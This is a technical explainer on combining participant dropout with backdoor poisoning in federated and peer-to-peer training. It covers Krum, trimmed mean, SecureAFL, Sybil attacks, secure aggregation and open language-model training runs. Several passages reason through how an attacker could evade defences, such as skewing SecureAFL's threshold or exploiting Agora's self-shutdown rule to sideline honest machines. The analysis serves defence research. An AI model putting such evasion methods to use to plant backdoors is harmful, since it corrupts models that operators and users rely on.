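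With six updates, each score depends on only two neighbours. Two identical malicious updates are at distance zero from each other, so one nearby honest update is enough to give both a low score. In the one-parameter example, suppose both attackers send 4. The closest honest value is 2, so their score is 0 + 2² = 4. The lowest honest score is 5, so Krum selects the value 4, well outside the honest range of −2 to 2. With all ten updates, each score depends on six neighbours, and Krum can select a pair of identical malicious values only up to about 1.7, inside the honest range.

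The proof also limits how much honest updates may vary. Their typical distance from the true gradient (the direction in which the average error grows fastest, so training steps the opposite way), multiplied by a factor η, must be less than the gradient's length. If *q* = *n* − *f* is the number of honest updates, the factor is given by

$$\eta^2 = 2q + \frac{2f\,\big[(f+1)(q-1)-1\big]}{q-f-2}$$

With two malicious participants, η is 6 for ten updates and about 7.3 for seven. For six updates, η is undefined because the denominator is zero. The condition is hard to meet even when no participant crashes, and it probably becomes harder as the model converges, because the gradient shrinks while the variation between participants may not. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' one-round backdoor also worked best at that stage.

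A weaker guarantee can still hold with fewer than seven updates. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) proves one for a version of Krum that scores each update against one more neighbour. It requires only *n* > 2*f*, which six updates satisfy. In the example, the extra neighbour prevents Krum from selecting any identical pair of malicious values above 2, because the honest value 2 then always has a lower score.

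A server could also replace missing updates with zeros, as Blanchard and colleagues' system does for Byzantine participants. If it did this for crashed honest participants, it would still have ten vectors and Krum's condition would appear to hold. But only four of the ten would be real honest updates, so the guarantee would not apply. In the example with malicious values of 10, Krum would select one of the zeros and the parameter would not move. This would stall training but would not help an attacker plant a backdoor.

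### How far can the result be from the honest average?

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, put guarantees for different rules into a common form. Let $S$ be the honest updates, $\bar x_S$ their average and $F$ the rule's output. The rule is (*f*, κ)-robust if

$$\|F-\bar x_S\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2$$

for any possible set of *n* − *f* honest updates. In words, the squared distance from the honest average is at most κ times the honest updates' variance. A smaller κ is better, but no rule can get below *f*/(*n* − 2*f*).

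The table gives values of κ for two malicious participants. The first row gives this lower limit, and the other rows give the largest error that the published proofs allow. *MultiKrum* averages the updates with the lowest Krum scores, here *n* − *f* of them. Bareilles and colleagues were the first to prove that it is robust.

| | Ten updates | Six updates |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible for any rule | 0.33 | 1.0 |
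| Trimmed mean, two removed from each end | 2.7 | 12.0 |
| Krum, version with one more neighbour | 7.8 | 11.7 |
| MultiKrum | 4.4 | 9.7 |

The four crashes triple the best possible κ and raise the proven limit for fixed trimming by a factor of 4.5. The server may therefore still have a formal guarantee, but a much weaker one. These are worst cases, so the actual error may be far smaller.

An operator who expects crashes could trim more from the start. With β at a third, the server would still remove two values from each end when six updates arrived. But with all ten it would remove three from each end, one more than necessary. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, worked out the cost of such caution. If the rule allows for $\hat f$ malicious participants and *f* are present, the best possible κ is

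$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}$$

provided $\hat f$ is at least *f*. Allowing for three when there are two raises it from 0.33 to 0.6, a cost that the operator pays in every round without crashes. Allowing for too few is worse. Chen and colleagues proved that the error can then be arbitrarily large, with the trimmed mean as an example. Proportional trimming makes this mistake after the crashes, because it allows for one malicious participant while two remain.

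### Why can a backdoor succeed within the guarantee?

Chen and colleagues analyse attacks on overall performance, not backdoors. A bound on distance from the honest participants' average is less useful against backdoors, because a small shift in the right direction may be enough to create one.

Even successful trimming allows such a shift. With ten updates, the server removed both malicious values, yet the result was 0.83 instead of 0. The two 10s filled both removal slots at the top, so the server discarded the two lowest honest values and none of the high ones. After the crashes, the same attack under fixed trimming shifted the result by 1.5, nearly twice as much, without breaking the rule. If the attacker pushes in the same direction every round and honest training does not counteract it, the shifts add up.

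The guarantee for the finished model leaves room for a backdoor too. Allouah and colleagues showed that training by gradient descent with an (*f*, κ)-robust rule reaches a model at which

$$\|\nabla \mathcal L_H\|^2 \le 4\kappa G^2+\frac{4L(\mathcal L_0-\mathcal L^*)}{T}$$

Here $\mathcal L_H$ is the honest participants' average loss, *G* limits how much their gradients differ, and *L* limits how quickly those gradients can change. The second term depends on the gap between the initial loss $\mathcal L_0$ and its minimum $\mathcal L^*$, and shrinks as the number of rounds *T* grows. The inequality means that the honest loss is almost flat at the final model, so small changes to the model would barely improve it. But honest data contain no trigger, so two models that behave identically on those data have the same honest loss, even if one has a backdoor. The inequality could not distinguish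 between them even if its right-hand side were zero.

An attacker who chooses whom to silence can also shift the average against which the guarantee is measured. The guarantee limits the distance from the average of the honest updates that arrive, which may differ from the average across all honest participants. Suppose the attacker silences −3, −2, −1 and one of the 0s. The remaining honest values are 0, 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 1.5. Fixed trimming then gives 2.5, which is 1 away from the average of the remaining honest values but 2.5 away from the original average of 0. The choice of victims accounts for 1.5 of that 2.5, and no rule for combining the surviving updates can correct it.

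### Sampling a few clients per round

A server that picks a small sample of its clients faces another difficulty because the malicious share varies from round to round. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random. The average sample contains two malicious clients, but many contain more. If the attacker silences 40 honest clients and the server picks ten from the 60 that still respond, the average rises to 3.3 malicious clients.

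The following percentages come from counting the possible samples. The third column shows the percentage of rounds in which trimming a fixed two values from each end can fail. The last column shows the percentage in which at least half of the sample is malicious, so no aggregation rule that relies on an honest majority has a guarantee.

| Responding clients | Malicious clients | Rounds with more than two malicious | Rounds with five or more malicious |
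|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 32% | 2.5% |
| 60 | 20 | 72% | 19% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| 60 | 5 | 2.9% | under 0.01% |

Rare bad rounds matter because training has many rounds. With 20 malicious clients and no crashes, the chance of drawing at least one half-malicious sample over 100 rounds is about 92 per cent. One such round could be enough to implant a strongly boosted backdoor, although later honest training might gradually erase it.

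Sampling more clients per round reduces the risk. If the server picked 50 clients per round, 20 malicious ones could never make up half of the sample, whether 100 clients responded or only 60. If only five clients were malicious, they would be very unlikely to make up half of even a ten-client sample. Silencing honest clients is therefore most dangerous when the attacker controls a substantial share of the clients and the server samples few of them.

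### What do older results on mixed failures add?

Computer scientists studied crashes and malicious behaviour together long before federated learning, though each problem is simpler alone. Meyer and Pradhan (1991), in *Consensus with dual failure modes*, cite earlier results that a system can reach agreement despite any number of silent participants if none behaves arbitrarily, or despite arbitrary behaviour from fewer than a third of participants if none is silent.

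For a mixture, Thambidurai and Park (1988), in *Interactive consistency with multiple failure modes*, gave the condition

$$N > 2a+2s+b+r$$

*N* is the total number of participants. The *a* asymmetric faults send different wrong values to different receivers, the *s* symmetric ones send everyone the same wrong value, and the *b* benign ones are silent or corrupt in a way receivers can detect. The last term, *r*, depends on the algorithm; in Thambidurai and Park's, it is the number of extra rounds of messages, which must be at least *a*. Each silent participant therefore raises the number of participants needed by one, and each asymmetric fault raises it by three.

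These counts assume that messages between working participants arrive and that a receiver can detect a missing message, which in practice requires a time limit. If an attacker blocks an honest node's message to some receivers but not others, the sender counts as an asymmetric fault. Under these counts, cutting some of a node's links can therefore harm the network more than crashing the node.

Lincoln and Rushby found a flaw in Thambidurai and Park's algorithm while checking its proof by computer, which they describe in *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model* (1993). In their counterexample, the sender has crashed and one of four receivers is malicious. The honest receivers tell each other that nothing arrived, while the malicious one sends each of them a different made-up value. The algorithm discards reports of missing values before voting,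 so each honest receiver adopts whatever the malicious one sent it. Adding more honest receivers would not help. Lincoln and Rushby developed a corrected algorithm and verified it mechanically. The failure resembles averaging only the updates that arrive, because both give malicious messages more influence by discarding missing ones.

*UpRight Cluster Services* (Clement, Kapritsos and colleagues, 2009) uses a weaker timing assumption for replicated services, in which several machines hold copies of the same system. It separates *omission* failures, where a machine fails to send something, from *commission* failures, where it sends something wrong. A system configured for *u* total failures, including *r* commission failures, stays correct despite *r* commission failures and any number of omissions. However, it is guaranteed to keep responding only while messages arrive within some fixed delay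 and no more than *u* machines have failed.

If *u* of the *n* machines might not reply and messages can take arbitrarily long, a machine can't count on more than *n* − *u* replies. Any two groups of that size share at least *n* − 2*u* members, and these must outnumber the *r* machines that might send wrong answers. So *n* must be at least 2*u* + *r* + 1.

The table compares the requirements when *f* = 2 participants are malicious and *b* = 4 honest ones are silent. For exact agreement, it treats the malicious participants as asymmetric faults.

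| Task | Condition | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, fixed count | *n* > 2*f* + *b* | 9 |
| Krum, original version | *n* ≥ 2*f* + *b* + 3 | 11 |
| Exact agreement, missing messages detectable | *n* > 3*f* + *b* | 11 |
| Exact agreement, no limit on delays | *n* ≥ 3*f* + 2*b* + 1 | 15 |

The same counting applies to robust averaging. Each silent participant raises the required number of participants by one, and each malicious one raises it by two, because honest updates must outnumber malicious ones. The higher totals needed for exact agreement don't apply to server-based training, where one server computes the result and nobody else has to reach the same answer independently.

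Clement and colleagues' protection against any number of omissions doesn't automatically apply to a learning server either. Their system can stop responding when too few machines reply, but a learning server that averages whatever arrives keeps running. A server could get similar protection by skipping any round with too few updates, which in the example means fewer than five for fixed trimming or fewer than seven for Krum. It would still have to distinguish late updates from lost ones.

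### Networks without a server

In a peer-to-peer network, each node applies an aggregation rule to its own neighbours' updates. Nodes need enough neighbours for this to work, but that is not sufficient, because groups of honest nodes may still trim away each other's values and never agree.

*Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc et al., 2013) describes the required connections with a property called *r-robustness*. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two groups of nodes that do not overlap, at least one group contains a node that receives values from at least *r* nodes outside its own group. In the paper's method, each node discards up to *F* values above its own and up to *F* below, then averages the rest with its own value. The honest nodes will agree if the network is (2*F* + 1)-robust and no honest node has more than *F* malicious neighbours.

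The reason is easiest to see with two groups, the honest nodes with the highest value and those with the lowest. Robustness means that a node in one of these groups has at least 2*F* + 1 neighbours outside its own group. At most *F* of these neighbours are malicious, so at least *F* + 1 are honest, with lower values if the node is in the highest group or higher values if it is in the lowest. The node can discard only *F* values on that side, so at least one remains and pulls the node's value towards those of the other honest nodes.

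If every node loses up to *k* incoming links, a node that had *r* neighbours outside its group still has at least *r* − *k*, so the graph is still at least (*r* − *k*)-robust. To be sure of tolerating *F* malicious neighbours after the losses, the network should start with a robustness of 2*F* + 1 + *k*.

Five nodes that all link to each other form a 3-robust graph. The smaller of any two separate groups has at most two members, so each of its members has at least three neighbours outside the group. This is enough to tolerate one malicious node. For example, nodes 1 and 2 start at 0, nodes 3 and 4 start at 1, and node 5, which is malicious, sends 0 to the first pair and 1 to the second. Node 1 receives two 1s, discards one and moves towards the other, and the honest nodes gradually agree.

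The attack can succeed if each honest node loses one link. Suppose nodes 1 and 2 are at 0 and nodes 3 and 4 are at 1. Nodes 1 and 3 then stop hearing from each other, as do nodes 2 and 4. Each honest node still has three neighbours, only one of them malicious, but it now hears from only one node in the other pair and discards that node's value as a possible attack. All four nodes therefore keep their values indefinitely, and the two pairs never agree.

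A network's robustness can't exceed the number of neighbours any node has, since one of the two groups may be a single node and the other everyone else. When a node's neighbours fall from 12 to six, as they did on average in the heaviest failures tested by Yar and colleagues, the highest *F* that this condition could allow falls from five to two. The *F* it actually allows may be much lower. For example, if two groups of ten nodes are each fully connected, and each node has one link to the other group, every node has ten neighbours but the network's robustness is only 1.

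LeBlanc and colleagues' result concerns agreement on a value within the range of the honest nodes' values. In learning, the nodes keep changing their models as they train, and they could all agree on a model that contains a backdoor. The result is more useful for showing how lost links can separate honest nodes than for predicting whether an attack will succeed.

ClippedGossip, a 2022 method designed for learning, clips the difference between each neighbour's model and the node's own before adding it. According to Gabrielli and Tolomei, its analysis focuses on the share of a node's averaging weight held by malicious neighbours, rather than their total number in the network. Silencing honest neighbours raises that share if the node rescales the remaining neighbours' weights, as in plain averaging. If the node does not rescale them, each missing neighbour adds nothing, as if its update were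 zero.

Later work on robust gossip has also examined how malicious groups exploit the graph's structure. Gabrielli and Tolomei describe tests of a newer rule, CS<sub>+</sub>-RG, on a "Two Worlds" graph in which an entire tightly connected group is malicious. Such a group is hard to resist. Suppose each node in honest group A has three links to honest group B and two to a malicious group that imitates an honest one. The links to B are in the majority, but if every node in A loses one of them, it has two links to each group. Swapping the roles of B and the malicious group would then leave the messages A receives unchanged, so no rule based on those messages alone can identify which group is honest.

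## Can measures that handle failures make a backdoor easier?

If training stopped every time a participant vanished, the network would be very easy to stall. Designers therefore let training continue with the remaining participants, accept late updates, or bring in replacements. When honest participants drop out, averaging only the updates that arrive gives malicious ones more weight. Accepting late updates and replacing participants can also help an attacker, though less obviously.

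### Training without waiting

In *asynchronous* training, the server applies each update as soon as it arrives and sends the new model back to that client. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SecureAFL*, write the rule as

$$w^{t+1} = w^t - \eta\, g_i^{\,t-\tau_i}$$

Here $w^t$ is the shared model at round *t*, and $g_i$ is the gradient that client *i* computed from a model that is now $\tau_i$ rounds old.

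The server does not need to determine whether a silent client has crashed, is slow or has been cut off by an attacker, and it has no way to do so.

Under this rule, silencing honest clients removes some of the honest updates that arrive between malicious ones. It doesn't increase the weight of each malicious update, because the rule involves no averaging. With 50 equally fast clients, ten of them malicious, about four honest updates arrive for every malicious one. If the attacker silences 20 honest clients, that falls to two. In an hour of training, the model then receives as many malicious updates as before but only half as many honest ones to counteract them, as it would in a synchronous network that counted missing updates as zero. If the operator instead trains for a fixed number of updates, the number of malicious updates also rises, from a fifth of the total to a third.

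Slowing honest clients down may also help the attacker, because honest updates then correct an outdated model while the attacker's updates are fresh. Some servers wait for a batch of updates of different ages, which lets them compare the updates with each other. *Byzantine Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Learning Systems that Exchange Chunked Models* (Donev, 2025) describes one such system, Catalyst, as an adaptation of an earlier backdoor defence. But if the batch is the first ten updates to arrive, an attacker who delays honest clients will supply more of them.

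### Defences built for late updates

Krum and the trimmed mean compare many updates computed from the same model, but an asynchronous server receives updates one at a time, so earlier defences use other checks. Kardam rejects updates that deviate too much. In Zeno++ and AFLGuard, the server computes a reference update from a small trusted dataset and compares each new update with it.

Gao and colleagues tested these defences, and their own, against a boosted backdoor triggered by a small square. A fifth of the clients were malicious (ten of 50 on CIFAR-10 and two of ten on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder image dataset). In each round, the server picked a client at random and gave it a model up to ten rounds old. Zeno++ and AFLGuard had 100 clean examples on the server. The figures are averages over five runs.

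| Defence | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | Tiny-ImageNet clean accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 100% | 38% | 100% |
| Kardam | 44% | 42% | 24% | 3% |
| Zeno++ | 37% | 54% | 36% | 3% |
| AFLGuard | 56% | 26% | 39% | 3% |
| SecureAFL | 71% | 3% | 39% | 3% |

The CIFAR-10 results provide little evidence about hidden backdoors, because any operator would notice the attack's effect on accuracy. The undefended model's clean accuracy was 78 per cent without the attack and 15 per cent with it, close to the 10 per cent that a model would score by assigning every image to the target class. On Tiny-ImageNet the backdoor stayed hidden, since the undefended model's clean accuracy was 39 per cent without the attack and 38 per cent with it. On that dataset, Zeno++ and AFLGuard stopped the backdoor as well as SecureAFL did.

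Longer delays weakened the older defences. On FashionMNIST, Gao and colleagues raised the maximum delay from 5 rounds to 50. When malicious clients sent random noise, Kardam's error rose sharply once the maximum passed 20, and eventually approached that of random guessing. Zeno++ and AFLGuard also got worse, while SecureAFL remained stable. An attacker who can slow a network may therefore weaken its defence as well as the honest clients' training. The delays in this test affected both honest and malicious clients, and delaying only the honest ones would probably do more damage.

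SecureAFL fills in for clients that have not reported. When an update arrives, the server measures how abruptly that client's updates have changed:

$$\lambda = \frac{\|g_{\text{new}}-g_{\text{old}}\|}{\|w_{\text{new}}-w_{\text{old}}\|}$$

The numerator compares the client's latest two updates, and the denominator compares the models from which it computed them. The server accepts the update if λ is no higher than the 80th percentile of all λ values so far. It then estimates what each other client would have sent by adjusting that client's last real update for later changes in the model. Finally, it takes the median for each parameter. With 50 clients, the median covers one real update and 49 estimates.

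The estimates seem to provide much of the protection. In a FashionMNIST test, attack success rose from 7 to 90 per cent in a version that applied each accepted update with no estimates and no median. Even late in training, though, the estimates were rough, with an average error of 59 per cent of the length of the real update.

A combined attack could exploit this dependence. If the attacker silenced 20 honest clients, the server would still count 50 participants, and the honest majority that the median needs would appear intact. But the estimates for those 20 would be based on increasingly old information. Gao and colleagues' proof assumes that the estimation error stays within a limit, which depends partly on how often clients send new updates. Their delay tests kept every client in the network, so they don't show how well the defence works when some leave permanently.

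### Replacing participants who leave

Suppose a server has *n* places, *f* of them held by malicious participants, and the attacker silences *b* honest ones. If the server leaves those places empty, the malicious share becomes *f*/(*n* − *b*). If it refills them and a fraction *p* of the replacements are malicious, the share becomes

$$\frac{f+pb}{n}$$

Refilling the places of silenced participants reduces the attacker's share only if *p*, the proportion of replacements that are malicious, is below *f*/(*n* − *b*), the attacker's share when the places stay empty. With 20 places, two malicious participants and four silenced honest ones, that share is 12.5 per cent. Four honest replacements would bring it back to 10 per cent, but four malicious ones would raise it to 30 per cent. In this example, the server does better to leave the places empty if more than one replacement in eight is malicious.

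An attacker can supply those replacements by joining under many false identities, which is called a *Sybil attack*. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) demonstrated one with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit. Two false clients labelled 1s as 7s and together had twice the influence of the only honest client with 1s. If the attacker had also disabled that client, no client would have trained on correctly labelled 1s.

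Adding fake clients may be much cheaper than silencing honest ones. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) prices fake clients at a dollar each in a network of 3,400 honest clients. With 378 fake clients, a tenth of the total, accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points, and with 850, a fifth, it fell by 9.5. These attacks lowered overall accuracy and planted no backdoor, but the same prices would apply to an attacker who wanted one. To go from a tenth to a fifth, the attacker could add 472 fake clients for $472 or silence 1,888 of the 3,400 honest clients. Where anyone can join, silencing seems worthwhile mainly against the few clients whose data contradict the backdoor.

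*MPAF* (2022) disputes the common claim that large networks are safe because attackers control only a small fraction of the clients, since that claim covers only hijacked clients and not fake ones that attackers create.

Networks can make identities more expensive, for instance by requiring a financial stake (*Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning*, 2025), or give newcomers less influence. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) tested the second approach in a system where nodes vote on whether to accept a new model. Equal voting failed when false identities outnumbered honest nodes, while weighting votes by each node's record worked better. Under equal voting, an attacker who silenced honest voters would need fewer false identities. With weighted votes, the attacker would gain most by silencing nodes with long, good records.

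In a peer-to-peer network, a node that loses a neighbour needs a way to find another. Yar and colleagues avoided the problem by not letting nodes join or leave during training. They warn that a network with open membership would need protection against an attacker surrounding an honest node with false identities. Crashing the node's real neighbours would make that easier if the node then looked for new ones. Donev notes that malicious participants may also manipulate how nodes find peers, and describes a defence called GRANITE that considers the history of encountered peers.

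### When a defence silences honest participants

A filter that rejects an honest update has the same effect on the model as an attacker who blocks it. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) criticises fixed-threshold defences for misclassifying honest clients. Bulyan, which combines Krum with trimming, can do worse than Krum alone because it sometimes discards honest updates, according to Donev. Clients with unusual data are the most likely to look suspicious, and they may be the ones whose training would weaken a backdoor.

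A defence can also mistake honest nodes for attackers. FoolsGold, proposed in the 2018 paper on Sybils, gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other, because false identities with a shared goal tend to send similar updates. Donev points out that it relies on honest clients having different data. In a network like Yar and colleagues', where every node had the same mix of digits, it might penalise honest nodes because their updates would be similar.

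The available figures for wrongful exclusion are mostly indirect. Bagdasaryan and colleagues considered a limit on update length for a word-prediction model that would have excluded the longest 5 per cent of honest updates. If nobody attacks and the values of λ stay in a steady range, SecureAFL's rule would refuse about a fifth of honest updates with a threshold at the 80th percentile, and about three fifths with one at the 40th.

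In FashionMNIST tests without an attack, this seemed to do little harm. Error was 12 per cent with the threshold at the 80th percentile and 13 per cent at the 40th. The estimates probably made up for many of the refused updates. However, overall error would barely show whether the filter kept refusing updates from the few clients with rare data, just as it barely showed the loss of a class in Severi and colleagues' experiments.

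An attacker might be able to use the same rule to cause wrongful exclusions. The server adds every λ to its record, including those from malicious clients. If malicious clients send very smooth updates, their values fill the bottom of the record and more honest updates fall above the threshold. When a fifth of all updates are malicious in this way, the server refuses 25 per cent of honest ones instead of 20. If the attacker also silences enough honest clients to make the malicious share a third, the rate reaches 30 per cent. These figures are calculated from the rule, not measured, and the effect is fairly small.

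### Hidden updates and missing clients

*Secure aggregation* lets a server learn the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any individual update. *SAFELearning* (2021) describes a common method, in which each pair of clients shares a secret number that one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 1, 2 and 3. A and B share the secret 5, A and C share 7, and B and C share 4. A sends 1 + 5 + 7 = 13, B sends 2 − 5 + 4 = 1, and C sends 3 − 7 − 4 = −8. The secrets cancel when the server adds these numbers, so the total is 6, the sum of the original updates.

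If C drops out, the server gets 13 + 1 = 14 instead of 3. The extra 11 comes from the secrets that A and B share with C, 7 and 4, so the remaining clients help the server recover those secrets and subtract them. But if C was only slow and its −8 arrives afterwards, the server can add the secrets back and work out C's update. To prevent this, each client adds another mask of its own, which the server can remove only for clients it counts as present.

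The server therefore receives only the sum of the updates from participants who stayed online. If it divides this sum by their number, it gets the average of those updates. It has no individual updates to compare, so it can't run Krum or a trimmed mean in the usual way. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that secure aggregation doesn't support defences that inspect updates. *Flamingo* tolerates dropouts but explicitly leaves malicious inputs, including backdoors, outside its scope. An attacker who disables honest participants and also submits a boosted backdoor update benefits from both the dropout handling and the secrecy, because the update is averaged with fewer honest ones and the server can't inspect it.

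The attacker can silence only a limited number of clients. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) explains that the server can't recover the sum once dropouts exceed the protocol's threshold. The round then fails, and the malicious update is lost too. *Armadillo* (2025) uses parameters that allow at most 5 per cent of clients to be corrupted and 5 per cent to drop out. With 1,000 clients, 50 of them malicious, losing 50 honest ones raises the malicious share only from 5 to 5.3 per cent. Random silencing within those limits barely helps the attacker, although targeted dropping could still remove the few clients with relevant data.

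*Efficient Dropout-resilient Aggregation for Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (2022) points out that a dishonest server could declare any honest client to have dropped out in any round. The paper is about privacy, but the same power would allow targeted dropping without an attack on the network.

Newer designs try to check updates without exposing them. *ByzSFL* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. *CrowdGuard* (2022) has clients test each other's models inside protected hardware. A malicious client can still feed false test data into that hardware to manipulate its own vote. In this design, silencing honest clients would remove their votes as well as their updates.

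### Open networks that train language models

Some projects now train language models on computers that strangers contribute over the internet. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) reports training a 1.2-billion-parameter model without requiring contributors to register or get approval. Two runs reported in 2026 were much larger, but neither project appears to have tested a combined attack or measured whether a contributor could plant a backdoor.

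In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model with at most 20 contributors per round. They kept more participants active than there were places, so that another could quickly replace anyone who left. A validator scored updates partly by whether they improved the model's predictions on small samples of text. The system also scaled updates relative to their median length, which should remove most of the benefit of boosting.

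On average, 24.4 participants were active per step and 16.9 contributed. Some of the difference is due to the limit of 20, and some of the rest to failed checks or poor-quality updates. Lidin and colleagues do not report how many of the refused participants were honest. The score may also miss a backdoor, because an update trained on both clean and triggered text could improve predictions on ordinary samples.

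Spare participants protect the run only if they are mostly honest, as the earlier calculation shows. False identities would be expensive here, because the project expected each participant to have at least eight high-end graphics processors. Silencing a participant also removes less than it would in ordinary federated learning, because the training text comes from a shared store and no participant has data that the others lack.

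*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day run that trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 330 contributed machines. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The system split the model into seven stages, and contributors could work only on the middle ones. Several machines held copies of each stage, and the project's own machines periodically averaged part of the copies' parameters, leaving out any contributor that took too long to respond.

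A central service checks that each newcomer runs unmodified software, and can later bar it by refusing to renew its credentials. A newcomer with an out-of-date copy of its stage receives averages for 400 training steps without doing any training. It then processes real data for another 100 steps, still with no weight in the average. This delay is meant to stop old parameters from undoing the model's progress, but it also prevents a malicious replacement from exploiting a crash immediately.

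Avraham and colleagues tested the design by shutting down up to five contributors in the middle of an averaging round, and found no noticeable effect on the other machines in that round or later ones. The tests did not include malicious updates. *Go With The Flow* (2025), another study of crash-tolerant training, stated that no work existed on training language models with Byzantine participants. *SENTINEL* (2026) has since proposed integrity checks for training that is split into stages.

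One of Agora's safeguards might make honest machines easier to exclude. A machine shuts itself down if it fails two of its last three averaging rounds, because a copy that keeps missing rounds drifts away from the others. It can rejoin, but usually has to go through the 500 steps without weight again. At the reported speed of about 170,000 tokens (pieces of text) per second, a step takes roughly 50 seconds. Rounds start every 20 steps, or about every 16 minutes, and 500 steps take about seven hours. An attacker who disrupted a machine's connection during two rounds could therefore remove its influence for about seven hours. Machines already leave 15 times a day on average, so a few more departures might not stand out.

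## Which defences limit combined attacks?

An operator facing a combined attack has to limit the malicious updates and make up for the missing honest ones. Severi and colleagues tested one defence for each task. *Clipping* shortens long updates, which removes most of the benefit of boosting, and *UpSampling* makes the server pick useful clients more often. Neither was enough alone in most tests of dropping plus poisoning, but using both recovered much of the lost accuracy. As in the team's other experiments, the malicious clients planted no trigger.

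### Clipping plus UpSampling

For clipping, the server sets a maximum length *C*, which was 1 in these tests, and replaces each update *u* with

$$\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\|u\|}\right)u$$

With a clipping limit of 1, an update of length 10 shrinks to length 1, while an update of length 0.5 stays the same. Clipping doesn't change an update's direction, so a clipped malicious update still moves the model in the direction the attacker wants, but by a smaller amount.

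For UpSampling, the server uses the attacker's own scoring method to list the $k_S$ clients that help a threatened class most. It then changes the odds of picking each client. With *n* clients in total, the probabilities are

$$p_{\text{listed}}=\frac{\lambda}{n},\qquad p_{\text{other}}=\frac{n-k_S\lambda}{n(n-k_S)}$$

where λ was 2. The server repeats the scoring every round and revises the list. If 15 of 60 clients are on it, each listed client's probability rises from 1/60 to 1/30 and everyone else's falls from 1/60 to 1/90. Listed clients then fill half of the places in a round instead of a quarter.

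The table shows final accuracy on the target class when the attacker could read all the traffic. Holders are the clients with examples of that class.

| Target class | No attack | Dropping plus poisoning | With clipping | With UpSampling | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia, class 1 (15 holders) | 87% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 94% |
| DBPedia, class 9 (15 holders) | 60% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 62% |
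| FashionMNIST, class 9 (15 holders) | 87% | 4% | 62% | 19% | 89% |
| EMNIST, class 0 (15 holders) | 80% | 0% | 6% | 3% | 35% |
| EMNIST, class 0 (9 holders) | 66% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 31% |

The EMNIST attacks were heavier. On DBPedia and FashionMNIST, the attacker dropped five clients and poisoned five. On EMNIST, it dropped a number of clients equal to two thirds of the number of holders and poisoned the same number, so with nine holders it dropped six clients and poisoned six.

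A rough count shows why that matters, assuming that the attacker and the server both identify the right clients and that the server lists as many clients as there were holders. On DBPedia, an average round has 2.5 holders before the attack and 1.7 after five holders go silent. UpSampling raises this to 3.3. On EMNIST with nine holders, the average falls from 0.9 to 0.3, and UpSampling raises it only to 0.6. About 0.55 malicious clients take part per round in both cases, so with UpSampling, honest holders outnumber them six to one on DBPedia but only barely on EMNIST.

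UpSampling needs clipping because a boosting factor of 10 gives those 0.55 malicious clients the weight of 5.5 clients, more than the 3.3 holders.

UpSampling favours DBPedia class 1 whether or not anyone is attacking, so the rise from 87 to 94 per cent on that class doesn't show that the attack had no effect. The fair comparison is with an unattacked server that also uses UpSampling, but Severi and colleagues do not report that result. The nearest substitute is UpSampling against dropping alone, which left accuracy at 96 per cent on class 1 and 91 per cent on class 9. Adding poisoning and clipping lowered accuracy only slightly on class 1, to 94 per cent, but lowered it to 62 per cent on class 9.

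Severi and colleagues also varied what each side could see:

| Accuracy with both defences | No attack | Plain traffic | Encrypted traffic, server sees each update | Encrypted traffic, server sees only totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia, class 1 | 87% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| DBPedia, class 9 | 60% | 62% | 76% | 70% |
| EMNIST, class 0 (9 holders) | 66% | 31% | 68% | 55% |

Encryption helps the defence because the attacker finds fewer of the holders. When secure aggregation also hides individual updates from the server, the server has to score clients from totals, so it finds fewer holders too. The defence still kept most of its benefit. Clipping is harder in this setting because the limit would have to apply inside the secure computation.

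UpSampling has a more basic limitation against backdoors, because the server needs sample data for whatever it wants to protect and has no examples of an unknown trigger. An operator that expected a backdoor involving striped cars might collect photographs of them, but it would have to guess correctly. The server also cannot protect everything at once. With λ at 2, the list can include at most half of the clients. If each class had its own 15 holders among 60 clients, the server could protect only two classes, and it would then never pick any other clients.

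A malicious client might also exploit the scores by training honestly on the threatened class until it earned a place on the list, then poisoning with twice its original chance of being picked. Severi and colleagues did not test this.

Clipping is the part of the defence that carries over to backdoors, because it needs no examples of the trigger. Newer backdoor defences go beyond clipping. In *DROP*, Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) argue that existing defences fail against some combinations of learning and attack settings. Their defence groups clients, tracks their activity and extracts harmless behaviour from their models by *knowledge distillation*, which trains one model on the outputs of others. They designed it for different shares of malicious clients. Silencing honest clients changes that share, so testing a defence at different shares is useful, but it doesn't reproduce the loss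 of particular clients' data.

### Two clipping limits in peer-to-peer networks

In a peer-to-peer network, no single limit on update length suits both a node's own update and its neighbours'. Yar and colleagues measured typical lengths of about 0.05 for honest neighbours' updates, 3.5 for the node's own contribution and 3.7 for boosted malicious updates. A limit low enough to restrain a malicious neighbour also removes most of what the node learns from its own data. When Yar and colleagues tried a limit close to 0.05, the model did not converge.

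They therefore used a limit of 0.1 for neighbours and 1 for the node itself. They tested these limits over 200 rounds on their 60-node small-world network, using handwritten digits and placing six malicious nodes in central positions. Attack success fell to zero and clean accuracy was 96 per cent. Without a defence, attack success with the same number of malicious nodes had reached 98 per cent by round 70.

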